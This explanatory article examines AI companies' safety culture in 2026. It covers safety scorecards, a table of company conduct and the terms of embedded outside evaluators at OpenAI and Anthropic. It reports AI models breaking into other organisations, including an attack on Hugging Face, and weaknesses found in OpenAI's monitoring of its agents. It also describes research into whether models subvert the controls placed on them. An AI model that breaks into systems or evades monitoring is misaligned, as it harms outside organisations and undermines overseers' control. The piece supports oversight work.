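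Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary, so its practices may have barely changed. The institute also rewards openness. Ten of its 37 indicators cover what companies share, more than in any other category. That is reasonable because outsiders can't check what a company hides, but a company that publishes its problems can get the same grade as one that has few.

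The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and some of its panellists run campaigning groups. This campaigning may make the grades harsher overall, but it is a less obvious reason to favour one company over another. The index also came out just before the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not cover that summer's accidents, disclosures and pauses.

Both scorecards ranked Anthropic first and xAI last among the five frontier AI companies. They differ on Meta, which narrowly beat Google DeepMind on its written framework but did worse on the broader index. Because both scorecards relied heavily on the same published documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

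### The tests by company

The table applies the same tests to all five companies. "Unknown" does not count against a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have the fullest rows partly because their conduct has attracted more attention, and a company with an empty row could be much better or much worse than either. The scores in the last column come from Stelling and colleagues, and the grades come from the Future of Life Institute.

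| Company | Promises under pressure | Costly restraint | Candour about break-ins | Resources for safety | Scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gave its alignment team far less computing power than promised, on unnamed sources' word; weakened its pause pledge | Paused training after accidents; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Victim went public first in July; faster with one incident in September | Refused chips to its alignment team; current staffing unknown | 33%; C |
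| Anthropic | Activated costly safeguards in 2025; dropped its pause commitment in 2026 | Paused some training after accidents; later delayed a new model by six weeks | Announced three break-ins up to three months afterwards; date of discovery unknown | 119 staff by an outside estimate, which it calls too low | 34%; C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Weakened its pause pledge and its framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; disputes the outside estimate | 20%; C |
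| Meta | Weakened its pause pledge | Says it delayed a Muse model; length and cost unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 21%; D+ |
| xAI | Released Grok 4 without promised results; dropped thresholds the model had exceeded | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16%; F |

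## What outside investigators can learn inside a company

Someone with inside access could fill in many of the "unknown" entries in that table. Anthropic's records presumably show when it discovered that its models had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI's presumably show how much computing power its safety researchers now get. During 2026 both companies began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff, documents and systems. They can ask employees what happened and then check their answers.

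### How to check an employee's account

Who picks the interviewees can greatly affect what an investigator hears. In the survey example, 24 of the 60 employees closest to launches thought that the company put safety first. If the company picks ten of the 60, it can pick all ten from those 24, and the investigator will hear only from people who hold that view. If she draws ten names at random, the chance that all ten come from the 24 is about 1 in 38,000. A manager asked to suggest people to explain the testing will naturally think of those who believe in it, so the company can give her a one-sided group without meaning to deceive her.

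An investigator should interview people of different ranks, one at a time, and ask them all about the same events. An executive may remember that the testers approved a launch, while the testers remember that nobody asked them. The panels that examined BP and Boeing learned a lot from such conflicts between the ranks' accounts.

Leaving out names is not enough to keep an interview confidential, because people on small teams are as easy to identify from interviews as from surveys. An investigator can protect someone who complains by interviewing the whole team and by treating each complaint as a lead to other evidence. If a complaint leads her to a log, she can publish what the log shows without mentioning that anyone complained.

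METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has proposed a similar mix of methods for studying incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, its approach involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Logs aren't distorted by memory or loyalty, but they don't record tests that nobody thought to run. An outsider may also need an employee to point out which of the many files to open.

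An outside investigator has to be free to publish what she finds. If a company can block unfavourable reports, every report that appears will be favourable, whether the company is careful or careless. Letting the company remove a few trade secrets does much less harm, as long as she can tell readers roughly what was removed.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester tells an investigator that his company rushed out a model on 16 March, before his team had finished checking whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The investigator asks for the records.

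| Date | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The test plan lists 400 tasks |
| 2 March | Testing begins |
| 13 March | The head of product signs a form that describes the testing as complete; the log shows 180 finished tasks |
| 16 March | The company releases the model |
| 27 March | The last of the 400 tasks finishes |

These records fit the tester's account, but there could be an innocent explanation. The testers might have decided on 9 March that the other 220 tasks largely duplicated the first 180 and could wait. The plan's edit history should show whether they did. If someone shortened the plan on 18 March, two days after the release, that would look more like a cover-up.

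Suppose the investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company had rushed the release. Testers often want more time, so suppose this one would complain about 60% of rushed releases and 20% of the others. His complaint alone raises the probability to 75%. Suppose also that she would find an unexplained gap like this one after 80% of rushed releases and 10% of the others. Finding it raises the probability to 96%. If she had found no such gap, the probability would have fallen to 40%, below the initial 50%.

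Once she publishes the dates, readers no longer need to decide whether the tester is honest or just bitter. But she has checked only one launch, and a company's culture consists of its habits. To judge those, she would have to check every launch of the past year, including those that nobody complained about. An unexplained gap in one of eight launches might reflect a bad week, but gaps in six would show what the company usually does when testing conflicts with a deadline.

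### The arrangements of 2026

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

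OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in production. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so outsiders must rely on the company's claim. Lying about the fixes would be risky, though, because METR may test the monitoring again.

The pilot also shows that investigators can learn much more than the public does. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

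In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the three investigators spent only six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the admission about the AI agents comes from the investigators' own report.

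Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, doing the work. In October, Anthropic gave METR much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

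Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

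On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares all these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Money and ties | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two researchers; code, documents and some technical staff | Funding unknown | Broad summary; couldn't disclose redactions |
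| Accenture at Anthropic | At an early stage and more limited than METR's | Anthropic pays; the two companies run a joint business group | More limited than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR planned to use its own money | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; agreed models, questions and periods | Funding unknown; earlier joint research | Two reports; redactions and a rule on interviews |
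| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment not yet settled | Funding unknown | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Own report with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Funding unknown; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

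The same evaluator can have very different powers at different companies. METR can examine Anthropic's practices in general, but at OpenAI its first task is to look for misbehaviour in a single training run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Saying only that METR is inside both companies would therefore mislead anyone comparing them.

### What Apollo may publish from interviews

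Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

The rule prevents some mistakes. For example, an engineer who works on ChatGPT's French might repeat a rumour about a weapons test, and people would take the rumour more seriously in a report by Apollo. The rule also lets employees explain how a system works without worrying that a careless remark will be published. And OpenAI can't later dismiss a statement it has attested to as one person's opinion.

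But under the rule, OpenAI could block publication of anything that leaves no record. Suppose the head of product tells a tester in a corridor to run the remaining tests after the launch. Apollo could publish the test dates, because they are logged. But the reason for those dates is only in two people's memories, so Apollo would need OpenAI's agreement to publish it. In a lawsuit against the company, the tester could normally testify about the conversation without the company's agreement.

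Reporting a refusal is of limited help, because OpenAI should refuse to attest to false statements and would also be tempted to refuse true, embarrassing ones. Suppose it would refuse every false statement and 80% of the true, damaging ones. Someone who thought a damaging statement was 50% likely to be true should lower that to 44% after a refusal. Readers also won't usually know what the statement was. The rule would work better if OpenAI had to choose between "this is false", "this is true but confidential" and "we can't tell", and Apollo could publish the answer.

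The rule may also make employees less frank. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can interview only authorised employees whom OpenAI has selected, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Approaching the team would take some courage after the October dismissals.

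OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. It also agreed not to withhold data or demand redactions merely because the information is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but OpenAI can still withhold information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and Apollo may find it hard to show that a stated reason is not the real one.

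Limits on interviews do less harm to the work Apollo has taken on. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. It can answer much of this from training data, logs and its own experiments. It would need frank interviews far more if it were asking why executives had approved a launch.

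### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

A company's Slack messages would be especially useful to someone studying its safety culture, because they show what people said at the time, usually without thinking that an assessor might read it. An investigator could see what managers tell colleagues who are impatient to launch, which is close to one of the signs that INSAG recommended looking for at nuclear plants. A company has fair reasons to protect its employees' private conversations and its commercial secrets, but an employee can read many of these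 messages.

Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed have also criticised the agreements. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment. Both men have a grievance against the company, but anyone can compare the promise with the published terms instead of relying on their accounts.

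*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, calls the access valuable but "not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements could be true even if assessors get far less access than employees have. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and thezvi finds that plausible. The accord committed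 OpenAI to less than Altman had promised, so the company could meet its terms and still break his promise.

So far, OpenAI has not kept the pledge. It might still do so, since it calls these agreements a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### Small teams and interested parties

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that METR's team at Anthropic would spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork, and that something would go unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

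Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but how much that matters depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a company mishandles one safety decision in 20, and investigators check 60 decisions picked at random from a long list. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision. If the company mishandles only one in 1,000, their chance is about 6%. A small team that chooses its own sample and can recognise a bad decision can therefore detect a careless habit fairly reliably, but it could easily miss a single decision that leads to a disaster.

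Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic are also a problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture has many other customers, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but it would still find it awkward to publish a report that drove away its partner's customers. Anthropic replies that the work is too urgent to wait for a settled system of funding, and that the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

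Goodfire's position is harder to judge. It reportedly turned down a takeover worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. But its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. CNBC reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse the companies' money. But it can't investigate inside Anthropic or OpenAI without their permission. An evaluator may worry that a company won't invite her back if she publishes a harsh report, and this could bias her judgement even if nobody threatens her.

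Reuters reported that both companies also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open, and the final terms with METR are consistent with that. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since even a few pages on how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a rival, but outsiders may need those same pages to judge whether the training is safe.

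Governments could take some of these choices away from the companies. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license independent organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor signed two bills along these lines in September, both supported by Anthropic and OpenAI, and a bill in Congress contains a similar scheme. Licensing would help less if each company could still hire the most lenient licensed organisation.

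### Whether anyone is examining culture

Most of these arrangements examine models and safeguards. That is valuable, but a company could have excellent monitoring software and executives who ignore its warnings. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The planned second Transluce assessment comes closer to doing so, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

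METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to an examination of culture, since METR can publish findings about the company's practices and talk to staff fairly freely. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with employees, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. If METR used private interviews to study how Anthropic decides on launches, it could learn much of what a friend's assurance leaves out. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but none appears to have announced a comparable arrangement.

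The outside reports published so far are mostly about what the models can do. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. That report worried people who fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help. None of these reports shows how Anthropic treats a tester who asks for three more weeks. At OpenAI, Transluce was not due to start until early December.

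California took a more hostile approach and sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state will have to prove these allegations. But lawyers in a case like this can usually demand internal messages and question executives under oath, and OpenAI can't restrict them to a list of approved employees. The state's lawyers want to win, so they will probably quote the most damaging messages they find, while OpenAI's lawyers will look for favorable ones.
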